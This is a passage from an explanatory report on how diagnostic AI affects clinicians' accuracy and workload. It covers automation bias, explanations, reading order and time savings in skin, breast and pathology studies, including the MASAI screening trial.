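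## What happens to clinicians' judgement when the AI is wrong?

A clinician who relies too heavily on a classifier can make two kinds of mistake. An error of commission is acting on a wrong flag, such as cutting out a harmless mole because the software labelled it melanoma. An error of omission is missing a cancer because the software didn't flag it. Both result from automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking. Clinicians can also ignore the software when it is right, which researchers call under-reliance or disuse.

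### Measuring the damage

The basic measure of automation bias is how often clinicians who were right on their own switch to a wrong answer after seeing wrong advice. Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, asked 223 dermatologists to rate 24 skin lesions on a scale from benign to malignant, first alone and then with an AI's rating on the screen. The researchers had set the AI to be wrong on five of the lesions. Their published counts give these results:

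| | Lesions with right advice | Lesions with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Dermatologists right, unaided | 67.3% | 51.0% |
| Dermatologists right, with AI | 70.5% | 43.9% |

Wrong advice lowered the dermatologists' accuracy by 7 percentage points, much less than the gap of about 27 points in the bottom row. The dermatologists were already 16 points less accurate on those five lesions before they saw any advice, so the lesions must have been harder. Correct advice on the other 19 lesions added 3 points to the gap. To judge the effect of wrong advice, we need to know how accurate the same clinicians were on the same cases without AI advice.

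The rate also depends on the denominator. The dermatologists gave up 82 right answers after wrong advice, which is 14% of the 569 right answers that were followed by wrong advice, but only 1.5% of all 5,352 answers in the experiment.

When weeks pass between the two readings, clinicians may also change their minds for reasons unrelated to the AI. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, then repeated the task with an AI after a two-week break. An estimate counted as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum for one kind of DNA test. In 38 of the 560 assisted estimates (about 7%), the expert went from right to wrong when the AI was also wrong. Another 29 estimates went from wrong to right. But some estimates near 25% would have crossed that threshold on a second reading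 even without AI, and nobody repeated the task unassisted.

### Planted errors

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known experiment on automation bias in medical imaging. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of suspicion for breast cancer, with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust them, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

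| Radiologists' experience | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that was too high on the scale. They averaged 4.0 on the study's measure of this bias, compared with 2.4 for moderately experienced radiologists and 1.2 for very experienced ones.

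These figures compare radiologists' accuracy when the AI was right with their accuracy when it was wrong. The gap therefore includes whatever help the right suggestions gave, and perhaps some difference in difficulty between the mammograms. It's hard to believe that this explains all 60 points among the inexperienced radiologists, who would have had to misread four in five of the mammograms with wrong suggestions even without AI. But without a figure for unaided accuracy, we can't tell whether the very experienced radiologists were better at resisting wrong suggestions or just better at reading those mammograms.

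*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) did measure how accurate clinicians were without AI. In the study, 457 US hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants saw descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be the cause. Their accuracy was 73.0% on two cases without AI. They then saw six cases with AI predictions, three from a standard model and three from a deliberately biased one. One of the biased models gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over, according to Malcom and Smith in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

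| | Prediction only | Prediction with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The explanation was a heat map of the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the prediction. With a biased model, the map could highlight something irrelevant, such as low bone density in an elderly patient, and so give an attentive clinician a reason to distrust the prediction. The heat maps recovered only 2.3 points of the loss. The confidence interval runs from a further loss of 2.7 points to a recovery of 7.2, so they may have had no effect, though a useful effect is still possible.

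At these rates, predictions without explanations would lower average accuracy if more than about a fifth of them came from a biased model. This estimate is rough because each clinician's baseline is based on two cases, which were different from the ones they saw with AI.

Researchers have also begun to plant errors in advice from language models. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 radiology residents 15 fictional, text-only breast-imaging cases generated by ChatGPT-4 Turbo, each with an estimated risk of cancer. Junior residents chose the right management 77% of the time when the estimate was right and 45% when it was wrong. For malignant cases, their accuracy was 92% with right estimates and 48% with wrong ones. Senior residents were almost as accurate with wrong estimates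 (89%) as with right ones (91%). Each case appeared with a right estimate for some residents and a wrong one for others, so case difficulty can't explain the gap among juniors. But nobody judged the cases without AI, so part of that gap could be due to right estimates improving the juniors' decisions.

*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025), which also used text, found a similar pattern. A language model's suggestions helped less experienced physicians but not specialists, and much of the benefit disappeared when the model's answers were biased.

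### Errors the software made by itself

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, studied how real mistakes by a commercial mammography product affected readers. Ten NHS breast-screening readers, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms unaided and reread them with the software six weeks later. On the 14 cancers the software failed to mark, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the software. Eye-tracking showed that they searched these cases slightly less when using the software, making 0.44 fixations per second instead of 0.47.

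On the 14 cancer-free mammograms that the software wrongly flagged, the readers' specificity rose from 21% without the software to 39% with it. The software marked any area that scored 10 or more out of 100 and showed the score beside it. This may explain the improvement, because a mark with a score of 10 may be more reassuring than alarming. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram with three marks, scored 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked something suspicious on it unaided, but only two did so with the software.

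The order of the sessions could also explain both results. Everyone read unaided first, so if the readers had become less inclined to recall patients by the second session, their sensitivity would have fallen and their specificity risen even without AI. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, reports that correct suggestions did not change the readers' eye movements, which is weak evidence against this explanation. A group that read the mammograms twice without AI would have settled the question.

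*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which false flags misled novices. Nine radiologists looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in arteries, on 20 brain scans with and without commercial software. Half the scans had a false flag, often on a normal loop in an artery. Without the software, the three least experienced readers were certain that these spots were normal in 19 of 30 ratings. With it, they were certain in only 7, and their requests for a follow-up MRI rose from 9 to 21. The three most experienced readers were certain in 19 of 30 either way. The software still helped the novices, raising their sensitivity from 69% to 100%.

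In *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology*, Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues (2025) report a similar trade-off for eight pathologists reading slides of throat biopsies. With AI, their sensitivity for invasive cancer rose from 82.7% to 88.8%, or about 19 more cancers found in 312 readings. But in five readings, a pathologist missed a cancer with AI after finding it unaided. The software showed a low confidence score with each of its wrong answers on these slides, but less experienced pathologists still followed some of those answers and called cancers normal tissue or a mild abnormality. The specialists' mistakes were less serious because they still diagnosed a high-grade precancer.

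### Ignoring good advice

Küper's dermatologists under-relied on the AI far more often than they over-relied on it. On 1,384 occasions a dermatologist was wrong and the AI was right, but the dermatologist switched to the right answer on only 139 (10%). The 1,245 missed corrections were about 15 times the number of right answers that dermatologists abandoned after wrong advice. Their accuracy rose by one percentage point to 65%, but would have been 79% if they had always followed the AI.

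The dermatologists even seem to have accepted a larger share of wrong advice (14%) than of right advice (10%), though this may be due to the scoring. The researchers counted ratings in the middle of the scale as wrong, so a dermatologist who started with a right answer could be marked wrong just for becoming less sure, while one who started with a wrong answer had to move past the middle to be marked right.

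*Calibrating Reliance* (2026) reports the same imbalance among more than 300 medical professionals in six settings, including endoscopy and knee MRI. AI advice raised their accuracy by two points on average, and under-reliance was more common and more harmful than over-reliance. Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024) state a similar conclusion in their title, *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*.

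I don't think it follows that clinicians should simply trust the software more.

The balance in Küper's experiment depends on the AI being 15 points more accurate than the dermatologists. If the classifier had been no better than they were, ignoring it would have done much less harm. Simply counting mistakes also gives them all equal weight, although a missed melanoma matters far more than an unnecessary biopsy.

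### Does expertise protect?

The studies seem to disagree about whether experience protects clinicians from wrong AI advice. Wrong advice had no clear effect on the most experienced readers in Kim's study or on the senior residents, and it affected Dratsch's very experienced radiologists less than their juniors. But Taib's experienced readers lost 32 points on the cancers the software missed, and in the 2020 skin-lesion experiment altered outputs made even the experts less accurate. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* (2026) describes a chest X-ray study in which clinicians, including experts, followed wrong advice despite a warning that the system was unreliable.

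Much of the disagreement probably comes from the type of error. Experts can inspect a spot that the AI wrongly flags and dismiss it, but when the AI fails to flag something, they have no marked spot to check. Kim and colleagues tested only false flags, which Taib's readers also handled well.

The tasks also differed in difficulty. The senior residents read written descriptions, and someone who knows the rules can get from those to the right plan fairly directly. Taib's readers were looking for cancers that they missed 29% of the time without AI, and a doctor who is unsure has more reason to accept another opinion.

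The wrong advice was probably easier to spot in some studies than in others. The false risk estimates given to the residents were off by 33 to 80 percentage points. Senior residents gave these estimates a median confidence rating of 1 out of 5, while juniors gave them 3. A real classifier is more likely to fail on lesions that experts also find ambiguous, where a wrong answer won't seem absurd.

Some apparent resistance to the AI's errors may also be a general reluctance to take advice. In Küper's study, more experienced dermatologists relied less on the AI whether it was wrong or right. Those with more than five years' experience gained 1.1 points from using it and the others gained 0.7, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

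The studies included few experts, and Kim's top group had only three people. Still, the evidence supports relying on senior clinicians to catch false positives much more than relying on them to find cancers the software misses.

### How often clinicians meet a wrong answer

Wrong answers are common in these experiments, making up 21% of the AI's ratings in Küper's study, 30% of the suggestions in the main part of Dratsch's study and 47% of the cases in Taib's. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) warns against applying Dratsch's figures directly to practice, because the radiologists in that study were responding to simulated advice.

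Missed cancers are much rarer in a clinic. In the earlier example of 1,000 urgent skin referrals, software with 95% sensitivity missed three cancers but produced 517 false flags. Wrong labels can be even more common. *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening* (2026) found that the software's diagnosis in one skin-cancer service matched the final histopathological diagnosis in only 28.6% of cases, partly because its designers had made it err towards the more dangerous possibility.

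A dermatologist using such software will see wrong flags every day and will probably learn to discount them, perhaps along with some correct ones. But missed cancers, at three in 1,000 patients, are too rare for the dermatologist to learn from.

It isn't clear whether experiments overstate or understate the danger. Participants who keep seeing mistakes may become warier than they would be at work. In the hospital system that Goldsmith-Pinkham studied, radiologists rejected fewer of the AI's positive findings as they got used to it. The Harvard researcher Jeremy Wolfe points out in a Diagnostic Imaging article (2025) that readers miss more disease when disease is rare. The same may be true of rare software errors. But a clinician with a real patient has information beyond the image and can ask a colleague.

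The total harm depends on how often the software misses a cancer as well as on how clinicians respond. If Taib's 32-point drop applied to skin cancer, and the software missed three of the 60 cancers in 1,000 referrals, clinicians would overlook about one more cancer than they would unaided. The software would make up for this if it raised their sensitivity on the other 57 by two points. If it missed 30% of the cancers, as it might on dark skin or the soles of the feet, clinicians would overlook about six more, and their sensitivity on the remaining 42 would have to rise by 14 points to compensate. In the pooled reader studies, AI raised clinicians' overall sensitivity by about six points.

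## Do explanations and the order of opinions make reliance safer?

Designers commonly use two methods to keep clinicians from accepting wrong advice from software. One is to show reasons for the software's answer, so that clinicians can spot a wrong answer. The other is to hide the answer until the clinician has committed to a diagnosis. There is little evidence that either method helps clinicians tell good advice from bad.

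### Four kinds of explanation

A heat map colours the parts of an image that most influenced the software's answer. The usual method, Grad-CAM, measures how strongly each visual pattern in one of the network's last layers pushed up the score for the predicted diagnosis. It then multiplies a map of where each pattern occurred by that amount, adds the maps together and stretches the result over the photograph. The review *Automated Skin Lesion and Cancer Detection Using Computer Vision* warns that Grad-CAM may highlight broad regions instead of precise structures.

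Even a precise heat map shows only where the network found its evidence. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda et al., 2024) gives the example of a map that highlights the lower left of a lesion. A dermatologist who finds a suspicious feature there will assume that the network used it, but the network may have responded to something else in the same area, such as a ruler or a surgical skin mark. The map can then strengthen a belief the dermatologist already held.

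Software can also show similar past cases, and the choice of cases matters. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) showed users three similar images, all with the diagnosis the AI had predicted. If the AI mistook a mole for a melanoma, the user saw three melanomas resembling it and none of the moles that might have resembled it more. The 2020 skin-lesion experiment avoided this problem by showing close matches from every diagnosis.

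A third approach names the visual criteria that dermatologists use. For the 2024 study, 14 dermatologists marked these criteria on 3,611 dermoscopic images, including black dots at the edge of a lesion and thick branching lines. Chanda and colleagues trained a network to detect each criterion, and their software diagnosed melanoma if it found at least two criteria for melanoma. It then listed those criteria and outlined them on the image. This explanation is easier to check than a heat map because the diagnosis depends on it. If the software lists two criteria and the dermatologist can see that one is absent, the diagnosis no longer follows.

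Text from a language model looks similar but can have a much weaker connection to the diagnosis. Xu and colleagues gave GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts images, each photograph and the diagnosis their own classifier had already made. They told it to give reasons for that diagnosis without asking whether it was right. The text was therefore a different model's argument for the classifier's answer. When the classifier mistook an unusual mole for a melanoma, for instance, the text cited the mole's asymmetry as evidence.

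### What persuasive text did to lay people

Xu and colleagues tested all of these except the named criteria, and also tested a prediction shown with only a confidence score. In their first experiment, 623 members of the public judged whether each of 12 photographs showed a melanoma or a mole. The AI was right on ten and wrong on two. The table shows how much people's accuracy changed, in percentage points, between answering alone and then seeing the AI's output.

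| Display | All images | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +4.8 | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map | +5.5 | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +6.3 | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Language-model text | +7.7 | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Compared with showing the prediction alone, adding language-model text increased the benefit of right advice by about half and the harm of wrong advice by nearly as much. People followed the AI more often, but there was little sign that they had become better at choosing when to follow it. The text's overall advantage over the prediction alone could be due to chance, and the extra harm from wrong advice was only just statistically significant.

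Text explanations were persuasive even when they were poor. Three dermatologists rated the explanations for correctness and usefulness. When the AI was right but the explanation was rated poorly, lay people did better with text than with heat maps or similar images. When the AI was wrong, text also weakened the link between people's confidence and their accuracy.

Across all displays, accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8%. Accuracy on harmless moles rose by 11 points, but accuracy on melanomas rose by only half a point, which could easily be chance. With the AI, people raised fewer false alarms but did not clearly spot more melanomas.

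### Were the physicians really resilient?

In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians had a harder task. They typed up to three diagnoses for each of 12 photographs, most of which showed eczema, pityriasis rosea (a temporary rash), Lyme disease or cutaneous T-cell lymphoma. Their leading diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time without AI and about 33% with it.

The physicians gained most from the prediction alone (25.8 points) and least from language-model text (17.7 points). Lay people showed the reverse pattern. The difference among physicians is not statistically significant, with a confidence interval from 21 points worse with text to 4 points better.

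Wrong advice barely changed the physicians' accuracy, and Xu and colleagues conclude that expertise protected them. *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (Zewe, 2026) quotes Xu's explanation that a clinician "already has a diagnosis in mind" and checks the AI against their training. That may be true, but this experiment was very unlikely to show otherwise.

The physicians were right only about one time in nine, so they had few right answers that wrong advice could change. Each saw two or three images with wrong advice, and about half answered alone first. If they were as accurate on those images as on the rest, they had only about 20 such answers in total, or roughly five for each type of explanation. A physician could also replace their own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis, which would leave their accuracy unchanged. The lay experiment had only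 two possible answers, so anyone who switched to follow wrong advice lost a right answer.

The physicians also made limited use of good advice. The AI was right on about 79% of the images, but the physicians were right on only 33% with its help. As with Küper's dermatologists, some of their apparent resistance to wrong advice may have been a general reluctance to take advice. The AI's 79% resulted from the researchers' choice of images. In ordinary testing, the model averaged only 48% across the four main diseases, so a clinic couldn't expect the same gains from it.

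Better evidence for the value of expertise comes from 320 medical students who did the same task and relied on the AI more than the physicians did. But part of that comparison uses a doubtful measure. The researchers called participants "deferential" if the AI was also right on every image they diagnosed correctly. A physician with 11.5% accuracy who ignored the AI would have a 78% chance of misdiagnosing both of two images on which the AI was wrong, and would then count as deferential. Because the definition tends to pick out people who get few answers right, it also affects the finding that deferential participants were less accurate without AI.

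The gap in accuracy between light and dark skin fell from 3.3 to 1.7 points among lay people and from 4.6 to 2.9 among physicians, though the change among physicians could easily be due to chance. In the experiment by Groh and colleagues, less accurate software widened the gap among primary care physicians. Xu and colleagues suggest that the two results differ because of the accuracy of the advice.

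### Explanations in a dermatologist's terms

In the 2024 study of named criteria, 116 clinicians diagnosed melanomas and moles first alone, then with the AI's diagnosis, and finally with the diagnosis and an explanation using those criteria. The explanations did not make clinicians more accurate than they were with the AI's diagnosis alone, but did increase their confidence in their own diagnoses and their trust in the software.

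More trust in the software is useful only when its answers are right. Chanda and colleagues found that clinicians' trust rose more when the software's reasons overlapped with their own. But the reasons will also overlap when the clinician and the classifier rely on the same misleading feature. Some of the added confidence may also have come from practice, because the explanations always came last.

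A follow-up did find a gain in accuracy. Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, asked 76 dermatologists to diagnose 16 dermoscopic images with the AI's diagnosis alone and then the same images with explanations added. Balanced accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7%. The gain is equivalent to less than half an extra image diagnosed correctly per dermatologist, and 20 of the 76 did worse with explanations.

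The researchers give several possible reasons why this study found a gain and the earlier one didn't. The newer classifier was more accurate, and the dermatologists no longer had to rate their confidence and trust during the task. The software showed only the explanation with the highest confidence, whereas the earlier version listed every criterion it detected, including doubtful ones. A shorter and more reliable explanation could well be more useful, but the study didn't compare the two formats. The gain may also have come from seeing the same images twice, and only a group that repeated the task without explanations could rule that out.

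The researchers tracked the dermatologists' eyes as they used the display. Without explanations, the dermatologists averaged 14.2 fixations (pauses of the gaze) per case when they agreed with the classifier and 19.6 when they disagreed. With explanations, the averages were 16.7 and 22.7. So the dermatologists looked harder at cases where they disagreed with the classifier, although those lesions may have been more difficult.

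Explanations don't seem to have made the dermatologists more sceptical. In the cases with eye-tracking data, they disagreed with the classifier 14.5% of the time without explanations and 12.6% with them. Much of the small gain in accuracy may therefore have come from accepting a good classifier's answers more often. In cases where the classifier was wrong, the researchers found no significant difference between the two phases. In Jabbour and colleagues' study of hospital doctors, heat maps also did little to undo the harm from a biased model.

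### Who should answer first?

Xu and colleagues also randomly assigned participants to a human-first or an AI-first order. In the human-first order, people answered alone and then again with the AI's output. In the AI-first order, they answered with the output on screen and then reconsidered after it disappeared.

The order made no clear difference to the accuracy of final answers. Among lay people, accuracy was half a point higher with the human-first order, with a confidence interval from 1.7 points lower to 2.6 points higher, so a large effect in either direction is unlikely. Among physicians, accuracy was two points lower with the human-first order, but the interval runs from nine points lower to five points higher, so the order could still make a difference that matters in a clinic.

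Even so, the researchers call their results "clear evidence" for a human-first workflow. They base this on the share of deferential participants, which was higher in most of the AI-first groups. The largest increase among physicians was 19 percentage points, in the group that saw language-model text. But the 153 physicians were split among eight groups of about 19, so the increase amounts to about four people. After the researchers adjusted for other differences between participants, it shrank to 12 points and could have been due to chance. When physicians saw only the AI's prediction, the adjusted difference was close to zero.

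The paper's abstract also reports that AI-first led to worse outcomes when the AI was wrong. The main comparisons of order pool images where the AI was right with images where it was wrong, so they can't confirm this. The share of deferential participants is at best indirect support, because it depends heavily on unaided skill.

The experiment may also have understated the benefit of the human-first order, because its AI-first participants had to reconsider every case with the output hidden. This second look is itself a safeguard, and a clinician who sees a label, agrees with it and moves on to the next patient doesn't get one.

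Committing to an answer first is not enough to prevent harm. The lay people in the table above had all given their own answer first, and they still lost 15 to 21 points when the advice was wrong. Raters in the 2020 skin-lesion experiment also answered first, and altered outputs still lowered their accuracy. Answering first might even make people too stubborn. Küper's dermatologists rated each lesion before seeing the AI's answer, then accepted only 10% of its corrections. None of them saw the AI's answer first, so we can't tell whether committing first was the reason.

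In *Who Goes First?*, a small study of 19 veterinary radiologists, Fogliato and colleagues (2022) compared the two orders directly. They suggest that AI output may help most when it disrupts the clinician's thinking as little as possible. If that's right, requiring clinicians to make their own diagnosis first could have drawbacks as well as benefits.

Regardless of these results, a human-first rule has the advantage of leaving a record of what the clinician thought before seeing the software's answer. Without that record, a clinic can't count how often the advice corrected a mistake or caused one.

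Zewe describes a variation in which the user gives a diagnosis first and the AI then suggests other conditions. This could help a physician who has overlooked a rare disease. It might also lead to more tests if the software always suggested another disease, so it needs its own trial.

### Showing doubt and withholding weak advice

Another option is to show how uncertain each prediction is. Every display in Xu's experiments included a confidence score or added an explanation to the prediction, so the results don't isolate the score's effect. Other studies give little reason to rely on the score. Low scores may have helped Taib's mammogram readers dismiss false flags, but some of Bellahsen-Harrar's pathologists followed wrong answers despite low scores.

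Designers could instead withhold advice when the software is unsure. Xu's lay results show why this might work. If the AI is right on a share *p* of images, the average change in accuracy with language-model text is:

change = 13.4*p* − 21.1(1 − *p*)

The advice does more harm than good when *p* is below about 61%. Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time overall, but 95% of the time on the three-quarters of images where it is confident and only 35% on the rest. Showing all its advice would raise accuracy by 6.5 points. Showing only the confident advice would raise it by 8.8 points, because the uncertain advice lowers accuracy by nine points on the images where it is shown.

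This assumes that people would respond to each piece of advice as they did in the experiment, and that the software's confidence is a good guide to when it is wrong. Both assumptions could fail, particularly on lesions unlike those in the training data, where a classifier can give a wrong answer with high confidence. Users could also mistake missing advice for an all-clear, so the screen should show that the software has given no assessment. The chest X-ray study by Agarwal and colleagues suggests that withholding advice could help professionals too, since radiologists did worse when they saw middling probabilities, but the study didn't test hiding them.

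The case for withholding unreliable advice is therefore stronger than the case for adding a persuasive explanation to it, although withholding still needs to be tested directly in skin clinics. Short explanations based on recognised criteria may improve dermatologists' accuracy slightly. Language-model text written to support a fixed diagnosis is risky for lay people, because they have little knowledge to check it against.

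A change in confidence can still be valuable if it leads to better decisions. In Xu's study, language-model text raised the correlation between physicians' confidence and accuracy from 0.08 without AI to 0.49, even though it didn't make them more accurate than the AI prediction alone did. A physician who knows when they are likely to be wrong can ask for a second opinion or a biopsy. To find out whether that prevents missed cancers, researchers would have to measure what physicians do when they are unsure, as well as how confident they are.

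## Does AI save time, and at what cost in accuracy?

Software that does not make clinicians more accurate could still be worth having if it saves time. Saving time can mean reducing the seconds a clinician spends on each image, the number of times clinicians read each patient's images, or the patient's wait for a result.

AI can reduce the time a dermatologist spends reading images but increase the time spent on follow-up. Suppose software saves ten seconds on each of 1,000 images, or nearly three hours in all. If its false positives lead to six extra biopsies that take half an hour each, those three hours cancel the saving, and a pathologist still has to examine the tissue. The six patients also wait longer for an answer than if the dermatologist had reassured them at the appointment.

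Two studies of hospitals that used AI to prioritise urgent scans found shorter delays but no clear drop in reading time. In a 2021 study of head scans by O'Neill and colleagues, the median wait fell from nearly 16 minutes to 12, while the median reading time rose from about five minutes to six, though the rise could be due to chance. In a 2023 study of chest scans by Batra and colleagues, reading time barely changed, but reports were ready 12 minutes sooner. Both studies appear in a review by Wenderott, Krups and colleagues (2024), *Effects of artificial intelligence implementation on efficiency in medical imaging*.

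However, reordering a queue doesn't add capacity. If radiologists work at the same speed, moving one scan forward delays others. In a skin clinic, one of the delayed patients could have a melanoma that the software rated as harmless.

### Fewer reads in the Swedish mammography trial

The strongest evidence on workload comes from MASAI, a randomised trial of breast screening in southwest Sweden. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram there, as is standard in Europe. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial assigned 105,934 women to either this double reading or screening with AI.

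In the AI group, a commercial program called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score. For scores of 8 or more, they could also turn on marks showing suspicious areas after reading the image without them.

An interim report on the first 80,000 women, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, shows how well the score sorted the mammograms:

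| AI risk score | Radiologists | Women | Cancers found | Women per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | One | 30,464 | 6 | About 5,000 |
| 8–9 | One | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | Two | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

A second radiologist would have had very few cancers to find among the three-quarters of women with scores of 1 to 7. The table leaves out any cancers that both the software and the radiologist missed, but the trial later counted those found within about two years.

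The workload figures for the whole trial come from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025). The last two rows come from the final results in *The Lancet* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026).

| | With AI | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Reads by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
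| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The number of reads fell by 44%, the same cut as in the interim report, and radiologists found more cancers with almost no extra false alarms. The main aim was to check that cutting the second read didn't let many more cancers through, with the limit set at 20% more. Cancers between screenings were 12% less common with AI, with a confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more. That difference was not statistically significant, but the result narrowly ruled out a 20% increase.

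Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but only about 11 fewer appeared between screenings (the rates correspond to about 82 with AI and 93 without it). Even at the favourable end of the confidence interval, there would have been only about 33 fewer. Many of the extra cancers would therefore probably have come to light more than two years later, or never. Finding them early may still help, because most were small invasive tumours, and Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the low-grade, non-invasive cancers that are most likely to be harmless. Longer follow-up is needed to learn how many of these women benefited.

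Lång and colleagues estimated the time radiologists saved rather than measuring it. They assumed a rate of 50 mammograms an hour, which put the interim saving at 4.6 months of one radiologist's work. The conclusion that AI saved time doesn't depend much on that assumption, since each read in the AI group could have taken almost 80% longer than a read in the double-reading group before the total reading times matched.

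It is less clear whether patients got their results sooner. In the announcement of the full results, which AJMC quotes, Gommers said that freeing radiologists for other work "might shorten the waiting times for patients", but this was not a finding of the trial.

Another way to reduce reads is to replace the second reader with AI. In a simulation with NHS mammograms, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* found that using Google's AI as the second reader would cut reading time by 32% and raise cancer detection by 17.7%. When the researchers installed the software at 12 sites, without letting it affect care, its threshold needed adjusting because the new images differed from the old ones.

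### Why a skin clinic can't expect the same saving

MASAI saved work by removing a second reader, but a dermatologist usually assesses a lesion alone. A clinic with one reader per patient can reduce the number of reads only by letting the software decide some cases.

Cancer was also much rarer in the Swedish trial, with about 5 or 6 cases found per 1,000 women, compared with 60 per 1,000 in the urgent skin referral example. Radiologists found cancer in about one in 5,000 women with scores of 1 to 7. In the skin example, 3 of the 426 lesions the software cleared were cancer, or one in 142. A quick look at a cleared skin lesion therefore carries much more risk than a single read of a low-scoring mammogram.

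The trial's images were also unusually uniform. Every mammogram came from one manufacturer's equipment and showed standard views of the breast, whereas skin photographs vary in lighting, distance and focus. Swedish women return for screening every 18 months to two years, so the programme has another chance to find a cancer it missed, but a patient discharged from a skin clinic may have no further appointment.

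Reading the image is most of the work in mammography screening, and teledermatology is closer to this than a face-to-face skin appointment is. In a face-to-face appointment, the dermatologist also takes a history, examines the patient and explains the result, so saving a few seconds on the image hardly shortens the visit.

### Seconds per image

The evidence that AI speeds up reading is weaker than the evidence that it can reduce the number of reads. In the review by Wenderott and colleagues, 22 of the 33 studies that measured time reported a saving, but three pooled analyses covering 12 studies found no significant effect. The reviewers rated the risk of bias as serious or critical in 40 of the 45 non-randomised studies, and as high in all three randomised ones. *Radiologist burnout* points out that more than half of the review's 48 studies had a declared or potential conflict of interest.

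Two studies of chest X-rays in routine practice had opposite results. Shin, Han and colleagues (2023) timed 11 South Korean radiologists over four months and made the AI's results visible in two of those months (*The impact of artificial intelligence on the reading times of radiologists*).

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| All X-rays | 14.8 seconds | 13.3 seconds |
| AI found nothing abnormal | 13.1 seconds | 10.8 seconds |
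| AI found an abnormality | 18.4 seconds | 18.6 seconds |

The radiologists saved about two seconds when the AI found nothing and no time when it found something. Even this small saving is uncertain. The X-rays in the AI months had fewer abnormalities, perhaps because the radiologists could see the scores in their worklist and pick the easy ones. The researchers also excluded the roughly 12% of readings that took longer than 51 seconds, which may have removed many of the cases in which a radiologist stopped to work out why the AI disagreed.

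In the other study, *Concordance rate of radiologists and a commercialized deep-learning solution for chest X-ray*, the median reading time at health-screening centres rose from 14 to 19 seconds after they introduced the AI. Reading slowed for normal X-rays and sped up for abnormal ones, the reverse of Shin's pattern. Shin and colleagues suggest that the different mix of patients may explain this. They also used a newer version of the same software, which gave more detail about its findings.

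In a large German study of breast screening, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025), radiologists spent 43% less time on mammograms the AI had tagged as normal than on the others. This doesn't show that the AI saved time, because radiologists would probably read easy mammograms faster even without a tag, and the researchers couldn't record reading times without AI for comparison.

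The same study shows why extra biopsies, though they add to a clinic's workload, don't always count against the software. After adjustment for differences between the groups, radiologists using AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and the biopsy rate rose from 9.6 to 10.4 per 1,000. The rise in biopsies could be due to chance. If it was real, the additional cancers can account for all of it, because a larger share of biopsies found cancer with AI (64.5%, up from 59.2%).

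There is little evidence on whether AI saves time in dermatology. The 2020 skin-lesion experiment timed only a second look at each image, which took a few seconds. Lee, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *AI-augmented differential diagnosis of granulomatous rosacea and lupus miliaris disseminatus faciei*, asked ten clinicians to tell two similar facial diseases apart in photographs of 30 patients. With AI, their accuracy rose from 64.7% to 70.3%, and their mean time fell from 10.7 minutes to 6.4, presumably for the whole set. With only ten clinicians, the drop in time wasn't statistically significant. The clinicians had also seen the same photographs five months earlier, so familiarity may have made them faster.

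### Pathologists against the clock

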